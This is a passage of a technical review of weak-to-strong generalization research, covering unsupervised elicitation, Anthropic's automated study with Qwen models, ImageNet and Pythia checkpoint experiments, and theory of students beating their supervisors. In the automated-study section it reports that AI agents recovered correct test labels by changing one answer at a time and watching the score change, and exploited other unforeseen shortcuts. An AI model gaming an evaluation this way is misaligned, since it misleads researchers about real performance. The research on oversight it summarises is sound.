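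*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, proves that under similar assumptions refinement leaves an error that more data can't remove. The student has no information about how its supervisor's examples are flawed, so it usually still assigns some probability to the wrong concepts. Suppose that after reading the examples in its prompt, it assigns 90% probability to the right concept and 10% to a wrong one. About one in ten refined labels will then come from the wrong concept, however many questions it relabels. Training directly on the weak labels also leaves a lasting error. An idealised procedure that corrects for the confusion between concepts would remove the error, but the researchers say it may not be practical for real tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

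### Doing without the supervisor

If the student's own knowledge does most of the work, it may not need a supervisor at all. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tested this with a method called internal coherence maximization (ICM), which looks for a set of labels that make sense together from the model's point of view. It scores a set of labels as

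score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

Mutual predictability is high when the model can confidently guess each label from all the others. On its own, this would reward giving every item the same label, so the method also penalises simple contradictions, such as marking two different answers to a mathematics problem as true. (The α here only sets the balance between the two terms and has nothing to do with the confidence loss.)

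The search starts with about eight randomly labelled examples. At each step, the program picks an example, has the model label it given the labels so far, resolves any contradictions, and keeps the result if the score goes up. Early on, it sometimes keeps a worse result so that it doesn't get stuck. After the search, the researchers finetune the model on the labels it produced.

The ICM experiments used Llama 3 models on three tasks. ICM matched training on correct labels for judging solutions to school mathematics problems from GSM8K and answers to questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. On the third task, choosing the more helpful and harmless of two chat responses, ICM beat training on labels from crowd workers. Simply prompting the same models often gave results no better than guessing, another case in which prompting fails to elicit latent knowledge.

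These results make a high PGR harder to interpret. If a model can reach its ceiling with no supervisor, a weak-to-strong experiment on the same task could reach a PGR of 1 even if the supervisor contributed nothing. The benchmarks had also been public for about three years when Llama 3 came out. Because their results looked suspiciously good, Wen and colleagues repeated the work with the labels deleted from the data files. That rules out accidental training on the labels, but not the possibility that the answers were in Llama's pretraining data.

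The researchers also tested ICM on a task at which language models do better than people: deciding which of two blog posts a man wrote. ICM reached 80% accuracy, as good as training on correct labels, while the researchers estimated human accuracy at 60%. As in the superhuman case, the human labels were poor and the model had more relevant knowledge than the labellers. However, the correct answers are written down, because the posts come from a 2006 research collection in which the bloggers reported their own gender.

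ICM did no better than random guessing on a task that the researchers designed to defeat it. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems, only one of which mentioned the sun, and counted the sun poem as the better one every time. They told the model only to judge which poem was better.

Llama 3 can certainly recognize the word "sun", so it had all the knowledge it needed to sort the poems, but it had no indication that the sun was the difference that mattered. Even quite inaccurate labels from somebody who liked sun poems might have provided one. Weak supervision is useful here because the right concept is not salient. The same may often be true of a superhuman model's knowledge, since no human text will have connected that knowledge to the question people are asking.

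In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found similar failures in less artificial tasks. One dataset contained true and false public statements whose political leaning was unrelated to their truth. Most methods sorted the statements by political leaning, whether the researchers asked for that or for the truth. Results also suffered on mathematics problems when the researchers added a distracting feature, such as a character who agreed with one of the solutions. No method they tried was reliable, including those that first trained the model on easy questions with correct labels. They warn that earlier tests may be too optimistic because the standard datasets often contain nothing more salient to the model than the truth.

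*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion from theory. Methods like ICM use no labels of their own because their supervision comes from pretraining, and they succeed when what the model learned in pretraining fits the task well.

### The automated study at Anthropic

The highest PGR scores so far also come largely from methods that use the student's own predictions. In the automated study, which raised PGR from 0.23 to 0.97 on chat preferences, Wen and colleagues used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student. They built three testbeds, each with a second test set that differed from the training data:

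- choosing between two chat responses, with training data from the HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 collections and further tests from RM-Bench and RewardBench 2;
- judging solutions to mathematics problems, with further tests on problems from AIME, a school mathematics competition;
- judging whether programs are correct, with further tests on harder programming problems.

The two researchers who set the human baseline tuned four methods, including a version of unsupervised elicitation. The study also included a prompting baseline, in which the student answered with a carefully optimised prompt and no weak labels. This baseline shows how well the student does without its supervisor. Most of the baselines had a PGR of only about 0.2, so the student's knowledge was not easy to elicit.

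The agents found better ways to draw out what the student already knew. One method, with a PGR of 0.93, searches the student's activations for a direction along which it gives opposite and consistent verdicts when the two responses swap places. The supervisor's labels determine which end of that direction means "better" and guide a short round of training. The method then adjusts the student, without labels, to be more confident and consistent.

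Another method, with a PGR of 0.78, treats the supervisor as an unreliable witness. It asks the untrained student which response is better, in several wordings and both orders, and estimates how often the supervisor is wrong on items of each kind. It then combines the two opinions with Bayes' rule. Suppose the student gives response A a 90% chance of being better, and the supervisor chooses B on a kind of item where it is right 60% of the time. The chance that A is better is then

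(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.86

so the student's view prevails. If the student had given A only 55%, the same calculation would give 0.45, and the supervisor's choice would win.

This helps explain what happened with Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's summary describes the method used in that trial as the agents' most effective, but the full study identifies it as this Bayesian one, which scored well below the 0.97 record. It improved accuracy by half a point, within the noise. According to Wen and colleagues, the base model's preferences between the responses were too weak to correct many labels, which is the 55% case. They suspect their way of asking for those preferences was too crude, since the model only chose A or B without reasoning first, but they didn't try a richer one.

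The transfer tests also suggest that some of the gain comes from what the student already knew. The agents' best method worked on both mathematics and code, but a second method reached a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics and made the student worse on code. The second method depends heavily on the untrained student's own predictions, which Wen and colleagues report were much weaker on code.

Some of the agents' other gains came from neither the student's knowledge nor the supervisor's. On mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and had the student choose it every time. On code, an agent grouped the programs by which language model had written them and worked out which groups contained more errors. Agents also recovered some correct test labels by changing one answer at a time and watching how the score changed. The researchers had not foreseen any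 of these tricks, which led them to use only the chat task for the main search.

A PGR of 0.97 therefore means that weak labels and the student's own judgement could together nearly replace correct labels on this task with these two models. It doesn't show whether the student worked out for itself what makes an answer helpful or learned it from other people's published opinions. The experiments come closest to separating these possibilities in the failure on code, where the student had less to draw on and the method that relied on its knowledge made results worse. But code differs from mathematics in many other ways, and the student's weak predictions may have come from a poor prompt as much as from missing knowledge.

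## What must pretraining supply if it does not supply the answers?

The language experiments so far can't distinguish what a student inferred from what it saw in pretraining. An image experiment by Burns and colleagues comes closer, because its students were pretrained without labels for any classification task.

The weak supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The task was to sort ImageNet pictures into 1,000 categories, such as household objects and dog breeds. The strong students were two DINO models, which are pretrained on pictures alone. A DINO model receives different crops of the same picture and learns to give matching outputs for them.

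AlexNet labelled the images in ImageNet's validation set. The researchers froze the DINO models, trained linear probes on their activations using 40,000 of these images and AlexNet's labels, and tested the probes on the other 10,000 images. The ceilings are the accuracies of probes trained on the correct labels instead. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Strong model | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | Student's gain | PGR |
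|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6 | 60.7 | 63.7 | 4.1 | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6 | 64.2 | 74.9 | 7.6 | 41.5% |

Both students clearly beat AlexNet, since the standard error of each accuracy is about half a point with 10,000 test pictures. The stronger model, ViT-B/8, gained almost twice as much as ResNet-50 but had a lower PGR because its ceiling was much higher. Burns and colleagues conclude that weak labels can work even when the student's knowledge of the task is latent.

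### What the pictures gave away

The students had no labels, but their pictures were not a random sample. The standard DINO models learned from ImageNet's training set with the labels removed. ImageNet's builders had searched the web for each category by name and asked people to check the results, so the pictures were chosen to fit the same 1,000 categories the model would later have to tell apart. Pictures of one breed of dog, for example, may form a dense cluster that the model can find without labels. Developers also tend to tune methods like DINO by checking how well the resulting models classify ImageNet, so labels can influence the student indirectly.

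In terms of the chess example, this experiment withholds the answers but leaves the student with much of the concept. Repeating it with a student pretrained on unsorted pictures, such as random video frames, would show how much the selection of pictures matters.

Some of the gain could also come from averaging out AlexNet's mistakes. If AlexNet confuses two breeds because of a detail that DINO's activations don't encode, its errors are effectively random noise for the probe, and about 40 labels per category may be enough to average some of them out. Pretraining is still necessary, since the activations have to separate the categories. But the probe would then be learning from noisy labels rather than eliciting a concept the model already had.

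The experiment also had no matched control, meaning a student of the same design whose pretraining included labels. So it shows that a student can gain without leaked labels, but not how much larger the gain would have been with them.

### Students from different stages of pretraining

Another way to withhold knowledge is to stop pretraining early. Yao and colleagues tested this with checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. They used all 154 public checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and, by their count, 317 of OLMo-7B, although the sampling rule they describe for OLMo would give about 272. The supervisors were models from the same two families with about 1 billion parameters each.

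The task was to predict which of two chat responses was preferred, using one dataset about helpfulness and another about harmlessness. Each dataset supplied 4,000 examples with correct labels, 4,000 for the supervisor to label, and 4,000 for testing. At every checkpoint, the researchers froze the model and trained a linear classifier on top of it in a single pass over the weak labels. They averaged the results over five random seeds.

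At roughly the first 15 Pythia checkpoints, weak supervision essentially failed to produce a student better than its supervisor. Accuracy then improved with further pretraining before levelling off and fluctuating. OLMo followed the same overall pattern.

Students based on the later Pythia checkpoints outperformed their supervisor even though their pretraining text can't have included the correct labels. Pythia was trained on the Pile, a text collection finished in 2020, and both preference datasets date from 2022. The Pile does contain many human opinions about what is helpful or harmful, so Pythia could have learned the concept from those. The study wasn't designed to test for leaked answers, and the same argument doesn't apply to OLMo, whose training text is more recent.

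### Is it a phase transition?

Yao and colleagues call the change a phase transition, a physics term for an abrupt change at a threshold. But they also write that performance "progressively improves", which describes a gradual rise.

A student either beats its supervisor or doesn't, so even steady improvement can produce a specific point at which the student first does so. Suppose a student's accuracy rises evenly from 50% to 70% during pretraining. It passes a 55% supervisor a quarter of the way through and a 60% supervisor halfway through, with no sudden change in the student at either point.

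Uneven checkpoint spacing can also distort the curve. Pythia's developers saved 11 checkpoints in the first 512 training steps, then one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. The 15 checkpoints at which weak supervision failed cover the first 4,000 steps, less than 3% of pretraining, but they take up about a tenth of the axis on a plot that gives every checkpoint the same width.

The evidence for a phase transition would be stronger if the change were sharper in larger models, or if it happened at the same point in pretraining whichever supervisor provided the labels. The study can't show either, because it has only one size of student in each family and compares each student with only one supervisor.

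The failures at early checkpoints are also weak evidence about the target concept. A model that is 3% of the way through pretraining lacks most of the abilities it will later have, including much of its ability to follow a conversation. Its supervisor had presumably finished pretraining, so the "strong" student was probably the weaker of the two at that stage. We would expect it to fail whether or not weak supervision depends on a latent concept of helpfulness. To isolate the effect of that concept, a researcher would need a matched control that differed only in whether it was trained on text about helpfulness.

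### What the probes add

Yao and colleagues looked for a more specific predictor of student accuracy than the amount of pretraining. At each checkpoint, they trained a linear probe on correct labels and compared its accuracy with the student's. They also compared the student's accuracy with evaluation loss, a general measure of how well the model predicts text. The table shows R², the share of the variation in student accuracy that a straight-line fit accounts for.

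| Student and dataset | R² with probe accuracy | R² with evaluation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Pythia, helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| OLMo, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 0.44 | 0.45 |

Evaluation loss did clearly worse than the probe in three of the four cases. It should have done about as well if general skill at predicting text were all that mattered. This suggests that the student needs its activations to separate good responses from bad ones, and that general progress in pretraining only roughly indicates whether they do.

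However, the probe has a built-in advantage because the student is also a linear classifier on the frozen model and differs from the probe mainly in training on weak labels. The probe's accuracy is therefore close to the student's ceiling. The high R² shows that students did better at checkpoints where their ceilings were higher, which would be true even if they always recovered the same share of the gap. The published curves compare the student only with its supervisor, so they don't show whether PGR changed during pretraining.

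The correlations also cover only the first 50 checkpoints. For Pythia, 11 of these come from the first 512 steps, when the model had barely learned anything. A few very poor early scores can produce a high R² by themselves. For OLMo on harmlessness, the R² of 0.56 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of 0.75, but the rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the scores, was 0.39. So the probe may be a much weaker guide to which checkpoint makes a better student once a model is past its earliest stage.

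### A mathematical model of the head start

Yao and colleagues also built a mathematical model in which pretraining supplies only a direction and no answers. The inputs are points in d-dimensional space, with a larger variance, 1 + λ, along one direction, v, and variance 1 in every perpendicular direction. The true label depends on where an input lies along a direction v*. The alignment ρ measures how well v and v* match, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they coincide.

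Suppose the inputs stand for chat responses and the true label stands for helpfulness. If the responses differ mostly in how helpful they are, ρ is close to 1. If they differ mostly in length, ρ is low, unless longer responses also tend to be more helpful.

The student then learns in three steps:

1. In pretraining, the student receives unlabelled inputs and finds the direction along which they vary most. With enough data and a large enough λ, this direction is close to v.
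2. This method can't distinguish v from its exact opposite, so the student keeps whichever of the two fits the weak labels better.
3. The student trains on weak labels, one new input at a time, and adjusts its direction w. The supervisor has a direction of its own that only partly matches v*, so its mistakes are systematic.

Without pretraining, the student starts from a random direction. In d dimensions, the correlation between a random direction and v* is typically about 1/√d, or 0.01 for d = 10,000. In the model, the concept is also hard to learn because the labels have no overall linear or quadratic trend along v*. The useful part of the training signal therefore shrinks at least as fast as the square of the correlation, to 0.0001 or less in this example.

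Yao and colleagues adapt an earlier result to show that such a student fails even when trained on correct labels. If the number of examples grows in proportion to d, the student gets no closer to v* in the limit of large d. The strong ceiling ends up below the supervisor, because the supervisor in their model has at least some grasp of the concept.

This result depends on the amount of data. According to the earlier work that Awano and Suzuki build on, the same kind of training can find a hard direction from a random start with about d^(p−1) examples, where d is the number of dimensions and p is at least 3 for a concept this hard. With p = 3 and d = 10,000, that is 100 million examples, compared with 100,000 at ten examples per dimension. Other theorists have also proved that an untrained student can beat its supervisor under different assumptions.

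### From a good start to an error floor

With good enough pretraining, the student starts in a region around v* where training on weak labels tends to move it closer to the truth. Let D be the distance between the student's direction and v*. Inside the region,

pull towards v* ≥ μD² − φD

Here μ describes how steeply the error rises as the student moves away from v*, and φ is the largest bias that the supervisor's mistakes can add to the average training step. If μ is 1 and φ is 0.2, the pull is positive when the distance D is greater than 0.2. When D is 0.2 or less, the supervisor's bias can cancel the pull or reverse it.

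The same trade-off appears in the main theorem, which limits the student's expected error after training:

expected D² ≤ c × (D² at the edge of the region) + (1 − c) × (2φ²/μ² + noise from the step size)

plus a remainder that vanishes as d grows. The weight c starts at 1 and falls with every training step, so the limit moves from the edge of the region towards an error floor. A more biased supervisor means a higher floor, and smaller steps can only remove the part due to noise.

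The theorem guarantees that training on flawed labels is very unlikely to move a well-pretrained student out of the region. It doesn't explain how weak labels could make a student more accurate than its supervisor, if we measure error by the distance from v*. When the student's direction equals the supervisor's, the weak labels fit perfectly and the pull is zero. If that direction lies inside the region, the first inequality gives D² ≤ φ²/μ² for the supervisor. The student's floor is at least twice that bound, so the theorem can't show that the student does better. If the supervisor lies outside the region, a student inside it is closer to v*, but it was already closer before training on weak labels.

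The proof also covers only a tiny region. For three example activation functions, its radius is between 0.6 and 6.1 degrees, so the student has to start with a correlation of at least 0.994 with the true concept. Yao and colleagues stress that these are worst-case figures and say that the region extends to about 50 degrees in simulations. But they set ρ to 0.65 in those simulations, and the angle whose cosine is 0.65 is 49.5 degrees. They checked the conditions where their set-up put the student, which doesn't show where the region ends.

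### What the simulations show

Other simulations give better evidence that the supervisor can help. They used 200 dimensions and a supervisor whose correlation with the truth was 0.5. A student that started with an alignment of 0.1 never did better than its supervisor. Students that started at 0.7 or above improved quickly, levelled off, and then slowly drifted back towards the supervisor's level if training continued. These students were ahead of the supervisor from the start, so their success is unsurprising. But in another test, a student that started behind the supervisor, at 0.4, still overtook it with the right learning rate.

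Simple geometry suggests how this can happen. Suppose training moves the student from its starting direction towards its supervisor's, and the two have unrelated errors. On the way, the errors partly cancel. If the student starts with correlation a and the supervisor has correlation b, the best point between them has a correlation r that satisfies

r²/(1 − r²) = a²/(1 − a²) + b²/(1 − b²)

For a supervisor at 0.5, this gives:

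| Student's start | Supervisor | Best point on the way |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.59 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.91 |

A student that starts at 0.4 can reach 0.59, which is better than both its starting point and its supervisor. If training continues too long, the student moves past the best point and ends up with the supervisor's direction, including its errors, which would explain the slow drift back.

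The calculation has no threshold for the quality of the student's start. A student with a poor start can barely beat its supervisor, while one with an excellent start has little left to learn from it. In between, pretraining helps by giving the student information about the concept, with errors that differ from the supervisor's. This fits Goel and colleagues' finding that students improved most on tasks where they and their supervisors made different mistakes.

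The simulations also show two ways in which pretraining can fail. When λ was only 0.05, the pattern in the unlabelled data was too faint for the student to find, and the student ended up no closer to the truth than a random direction, whatever the value of ρ. When ρ was 0.1, the student failed even if λ was large, because the strong pattern it found had little to do with the task. Llama 3's failure on the poems about the sun was similar.

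Unlabelled text could therefore be enough for a language model, as long as the text varies noticeably in the way that matters for the task. Human judgements are one source of this variation. Text full of reviews and advice makes the difference between good and bad answers more prominent, even when it contains no answer to any test question. Deleting those judgements could lower λ, ρ or both, and the theory can't predict by how much. ImageNet's selection of pictures probably raises one or both, because it makes differences between the test categories a large part of what DINO learns from.

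### Other kinds of head start

In that theory, pretraining gives the student a rough version of the whole concept. Other theories assume something different:

| Theory | What pretraining supplies | What the supervisor supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | A starting direction near the true concept | The choice between two opposite directions, and some corrections |
| *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, linear model | A preference for one direction | An imperfect estimate of the target |
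| *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, two-part model | The hard part of the task | The easy part |
| Awano and Suzuki | A small set of directions that includes the right one | Which direction is right |

The linear model uses ridge regression, which fits the labels while penalising large coefficients. Pretraining lowers the student's penalty along one direction, and ζ measures how well that direction matches the target. The difference in test error is then

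student error − supervisor error = Δ − ζ² × B

where Δ is the difference for a student without pretraining, and B is the benefit of a perfectly matched direction. B is never negative. If the supervisor already uses the best possible penalty, Δ isn't negative either, so in this model the student can't win without pretraining.

Suppose Δ is 0.02 and B is 0.05. The student's error is 0.0075 higher than the supervisor's at ζ = 0.5 and 0.012 lower at ζ = 0.8. The two errors are equal at about ζ = 0.63, but the student's error falls smoothly through that point, so this is another case in which success begins at a definite point without any abrupt change in the student.

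*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* illustrates its two-part model with a conversation in an unfamiliar language. The student can reason but doesn't know the language's vocabulary and grammar, while the supervisor has learned both but can't reason well.

Here the supervisor teaches the student something as well as eliciting what it already knows. This resembles the complementary knowledge that Goel and colleagues found, except that the student can't do the task without the supervisor's contribution. The proof covers a single training step and assumes that the hard skill is already built into the student's weights. It shows that the weights align with both skills after that step, but not that the student's answers are more accurate than the supervisor's.

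Awano and Suzuki assume that pretraining supplies less. It narrows the right direction to a subspace with s dimensions, much smaller than the full space, but doesn't identify the direction itself. The supervisor's labels then help the student find it. This is close to the original idea of elicitation. The number of examples the student needs grows with s^1.5 and doesn't depend on the size of the full space. In a simulation with 1,024 dimensions and a subspace of 128, many of the student's neurons for the task reached a correlation of about 0.95 with the right direction.

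This proof works only if the supervisor is very accurate, with an error not much above 1/√s, which is about 0.09 for s = 128 if we ignore constant factors. Almost all the training inputs must also come from the task's own subspace, and the target function must be symmetric around zero. Even then, the proof guarantees only that the student reaches the supervisor's level of error, so the student's PGR on the target task could be 0. Awano and Suzuki count the student as surpassing its supervisor because it learns the task and keeps other skills that a specialised supervisor never had.

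They also report that weak supervision works better than ordinary finetuning on correct labels. In their simulation, the student still hadn't fully learned the target after 20 million steps of ordinary finetuning. By then, finetuning had also pulled neurons that belonged to another task towards the target, raising their correlation with it to about 0.8, so the student was losing its skill at the other task.

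This comparison changes the inputs and the form of the labels as well as their source. With weak supervision, the student trained mostly on inputs from the small subspace and on a transformed version of the labels. With ordinary finetuning, it trained on untransformed labels for inputs from all 1,024 dimensions. Awano and Suzuki note that the transformation alone wouldn't close the gap when the subspace is small enough, since a student searching the full space needs more examples. But if the student received correct labels for inputs from the subspace, with the same transformation, the supervisor's errors would disappear from the bound and the guarantee could only improve. The advantage comes from searching a smaller space, which the student's pretraining makes possible.

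## Can a student trained from scratch beat its supervisor?

A student that starts with random weights has no latent answers. If it beats its supervisor, the gain must come from the labels, the student's design or the way it learns. Theorists have proved that such gains are possible, and researchers have measured one in chess. These results make ordinary experiments harder to interpret, because some of a pretrained student's gain could also arise without elicitation.

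### Two supervisors with the same accuracy

Suppose every item has three attributes, each equally likely to be yes or no, and the right answer is the value that at least two of them share. This gives eight equally common kinds of item.

Supervisor A reports only the first attribute. It is wrong when the other two attributes agree with each other and differ from the first. That happens for two of the eight kinds, so A is right 75% of the time. The first attribute predicts all of A's labels, so a student with no prior knowledge learns that rule and also scores 75%. With correct labels it would have scored 100%, so its PGR is (75 − 75) / (100 − 75) = 0. More labels from A don't help, because they all fit the same wrong rule.

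Supervisor B gives the right answer but flips it at random on 25% of the items, so it is also right 75% of the time. For each kind of item, the student receives a mixture of yes and no labels and can learn to give the more common one:

| Labels for each kind of item | Student's accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 0 |
| 3 | 84.4% | 0.38 |
| 5 | 89.6% | 0.59 |
| 11 | 96.6% | 0.86 |
| 21 | 99.4% | 0.97 |

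With 168 labels in total, the student comes close to its ceiling, reaching a PGR of 0.97. The same PGR from a language model would look like very successful elicitation, but this student had no knowledge of the majority rule before training.

Whether a mistake counts as random also depends on the student. A student might be able to count how many attributes are yes but not tell which ones. Suppose it is trained on Supervisor A's labels. When two attributes are yes, the first is one of them in two cases out of three, so the label is usually yes. When only one is yes, the label is usually no. If the student gives the most common label for each count, it has learned the majority rule and its PGR is 1.

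Supervisor A's mistakes are completely systematic, but they are effectively noise to a student that can't represent the rule behind them. Nobody gave this student any answers, but its designer did build in the fact that the order of the attributes doesn't matter in this task.

### Gains from misfit

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a general result of this kind. They measure error as the average squared difference from the truth, and misfit as the average squared difference between the trained student's outputs and the weak labels. Then, under their assumptions,

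student error ≤ supervisor error − misfit

The proof is geometric. The set of functions the student can learn contains the true function and is convex, meaning that any blend of two functions in the set is also in it. Training on weak labels picks the function in the set closest to the supervisor. The lines from that function to the supervisor and to the true function meet at a right angle or wider, so the inequality follows from Pythagoras' theorem.

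In the majority example, code yes as 1 and no as 0, and let the student output fractions. The counting student then outputs the count divided by three:

| Supervisor and student | Supervisor's error | Misfit | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, unrestricted student | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, counting student | 0.25 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| B, unrestricted student | 0.25 | 0.188 | 0.063 |

In each row, the student's error is exactly the supervisor's error minus the misfit. Rounding the outputs to 0 or 1 gives the accuracies above.

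Misfit is an attractive measure because researchers can compute it without correct labels. But it guarantees a gain only if the student can learn the true function. For example, a student that can only output 0.5 has a misfit of 0.25 with either supervisor, which would imply an error of zero, but its actual error is 0.25.

The student in this theory starts with better features. It keeps its pretrained representation fixed and trains only a last layer, so the theorem assumes that such a layer can represent the true function. A version of the theorem drops this assumption, but its guarantee weakens as the best function the student could learn from correct labels gets further from the true one.

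### Stopping before the mistakes arrive

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) studies a student with no pretraining. Both models are two-layer networks with fixed random weights in the lower layer. Training adjusts only the top layer, which starts at zero in the student. The supervisor learns the truth as well as its few neurons allow, and the student, which has many more, learns from the supervisor's outputs. Medvedev and colleagues attribute the student's gain over the supervisor simply to the student's larger size.

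The gain also depends on when training stops. The student learns simple patterns, such as a steady upward trend, much faster than complicated ones. If it learns a pattern at rate ψ, then by time t it has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−ψt) of that pattern from the supervisor's outputs.

Suppose the truth is a single simple pattern of size 1 and the supervisor's squared error is 0.1. Because the supervisor is the best fit its neurons allow, its error divides in a fixed way. It reproduces the true pattern at 0.9 of its proper size, which accounts for 0.1² = 0.01 of the error. The other 0.09 consists of spurious patterns that a network with so few neurons can't avoid. If the student learns the true pattern at speed 1 and the spurious ones at speed 0.01, its error changes like this:

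| Training time | Student's error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.186 |
| 5 | 0.011 |
| 50 | 0.024 |
| 500 | 0.099 |

At time 5 the student has learned nearly all of the true pattern and very little of the rest, but by time 500 it has copied its supervisor.

The student's error can't fall below 0.01, the square of the supervisor's error, because the weak labels contain the true pattern at only 0.9 of its size. Medvedev and colleagues prove a similar limit for their networks, where the student's error is never lower than three quarters of the square of the supervisor's. The student can therefore improve proportionally more on a good supervisor than on a poor one. An error of 0.1 could fall to about 0.01, but an error of 0.8 could only fall to about 0.5.

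In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) find that a student's error can be as low as the square of its supervisor's error, up to a constant factor, if the true function is a pattern of one degree of complexity. For standard ReLU networks, this result relies on an approximation that they checked in simulations but haven't proved. The gain can be smaller if the true function mixes simple and complicated patterns, because these need different stopping times. Their formula for the best stopping time uses the supervisor's true error and the complexity of the true function, and people supervising a superhuman model wouldn't know either.

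Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* that a related kind of student may reduce its error at the best possible rate, even when more data doesn't reduce its supervisor's error.

None of this would help Supervisor A's student. Early stopping lets a student leave out parts of its supervisor's output, but not add information the output lacks. Supervisor A's labels contain no information about the second and third attributes, so the student can't learn them from those labels, whenever training stops.

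### Learning a hard feature from an easy one

A student trained from scratch can also learn a skill that its supervisor lacks. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) uses data that resemble pictures made of patches. Some patches contain an easy signal, such as a dog's face, some contain a hard one, such as its tail, and others contain only noise. The supervisor is a linear network. The hard signal can appear with either sign, so its effects on a linear model cancel out, and the supervisor can only guess at pictures that have the hard signal but not the easy one. The student starts from random weights, but it has an extra layer and could in principle classify every picture correctly.

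Suppose 60 out of 100 pictures show only the face, 30 show both face and tail, and 10 show only the tail. The supervisor correctly labels the 90 pictures that show a face and guesses about 5 of the other 10 correctly. The student sees the tail with a correct label 35 times and with a wrong one 5 times. If it learns what the tail means, it can classify new pictures that show only a tail, and its accuracy reaches 100%, compared with the supervisor's 95%.

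The proof requires pictures with both signals to be much more common than pictures with only the hard one. The supervisor's mistakes must also look random to the student. If the supervisor always mislabelled pictures that showed only a tail, a sufficiently flexible student could learn to give a different label to pictures with a tail but no face.

The outcome then depends on the amount of data. With plenty of data, the student reaches nearly zero error on new pictures early in training, when its predictions still differ from some of the weak labels. When Oh and colleagues continued training until the student fitted every label, its error on new pictures rose almost to the supervisor's level.

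With less data, the student fits the wrong labels by memorising the noise in individual pictures. This does little harm if the student also has enough examples to learn the real signals, which is called benign overfitting. With too few examples, the memorised noise dominates and the student performs worse.

### Weak labels that are barely better than guessing

*Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) analyses a more extreme case, in which the student starts with better features. Both models are linear classifiers whose features stand for what they learned in pretraining. The direction that determines the right answer stands out more in the student's features than in the supervisor's. The supervisor trains on a small set of correct labels and does barely better than guessing. The student trains on a much larger set of weak labels, and as that set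 grows, its accuracy can rise from chance to almost perfect.

Enough labels can make up for very low accuracy. If Supervisor B were right only 51% of the time, the student would need about 9,600 labels for each kind of item to have a 97.5% chance of picking the right answer.

This student fits every weak label, including the wrong ones, and could represent its supervisor exactly. It does not copy the supervisor because it has many more features than labels, so it can fit the wrong labels through tiny adjustments spread over a huge number of irrelevant features. On new items, these adjustments mostly cancel out.

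Wu and Sahai also identify settings where the same student would do no better than guessing if it trained on the supervisor's small set of correct labels. If a researcher used that run as the strong ceiling, the weak-to-strong student would score far above it. In some settings, the standard method for finding prominent directions in unlabelled data would fail too. So the student's head start can be much weaker than the ready-made concept that Yao and colleagues assume in their mathematical model.

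### Why random starts fail in other theories

Yao and colleagues proved that a randomly initialized student can fail even with correct labels, which seems to conflict with the results for untrained students. In an appendix, they argue that the misfit theory and Wu and Sahai's model still depend on pretraining, because both assume good features. They accept that the students of Medvedev and colleagues and of Oh and colleagues need no pretraining. But they argue that such results show only that gains are possible under particular conditions, whereas pretraining makes gains reliable in large language models.

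The appendix doesn't work through the mathematics, but the assumptions differ enough to explain the results. Yao and colleagues' student has to find one direction in a d-dimensional space, with limited data and no linear trend to guide it.

In the random-feature networks, the student's lower layer stays fixed, so it never has to search for a direction, and finding the best top layer is an easy optimisation problem. The difficulty is the network size required. In Oliveira and Paquette's analysis, the supervisor needs more than about d^k neurons to learn a pattern of degree k. For d = 10,000, it needs more than 10,000 neurons for a linear trend (degree 1) and more than a trillion for a cubic one (degree 3). Training time grows at a similar rate, and the theory assumes unlimited data. Oh and colleagues' student does have to learn its own features, but the easy signal gives it a linear trend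 to follow from the start.

An untrained student can therefore succeed when the concept is easy or when data and computation are nearly unlimited, but typical language tasks meet neither condition. A transformer with random weights and a few thousand labelled science questions would have to learn English before it could learn any science, so it would probably do little better than guessing even with correct labels. Training from scratch ensures that the student doesn't already know the answers, but on such tasks it also leaves the student too weak to be worth supervising.

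An untrained model with the same design as the pretrained student could still serve as a control. If a researcher trains both on the same weak labels, any gain the untrained model makes over the supervisor can't come from elicitation. This control works best on tasks that a model can learn from the training data alone, such as classifying small images or playing chess.

### Chess players that outplay their sources

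In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained 50-million-parameter transformers from scratch on records of human chess games from the Lichess server. The full collection had about a billion games, but each model trained only on games between players rated below 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models received each game as a string of text and had to predict the next character, without being told the rules or which moves were good.

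The researchers then had each model play 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish. The models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 1500 should score about 95% against one rated 1000, so the model capped at 1000 was far better than anyone whose games it had trained on. The model capped at 1500 didn't surpass the players it had trained on.

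The two successful models did this only at a low sampling temperature. A model gives each possible move a probability. At temperature 1 it picks each move with that probability, and near temperature 0 it almost always plays the most probable one. The best results came at a temperature of 0.001.

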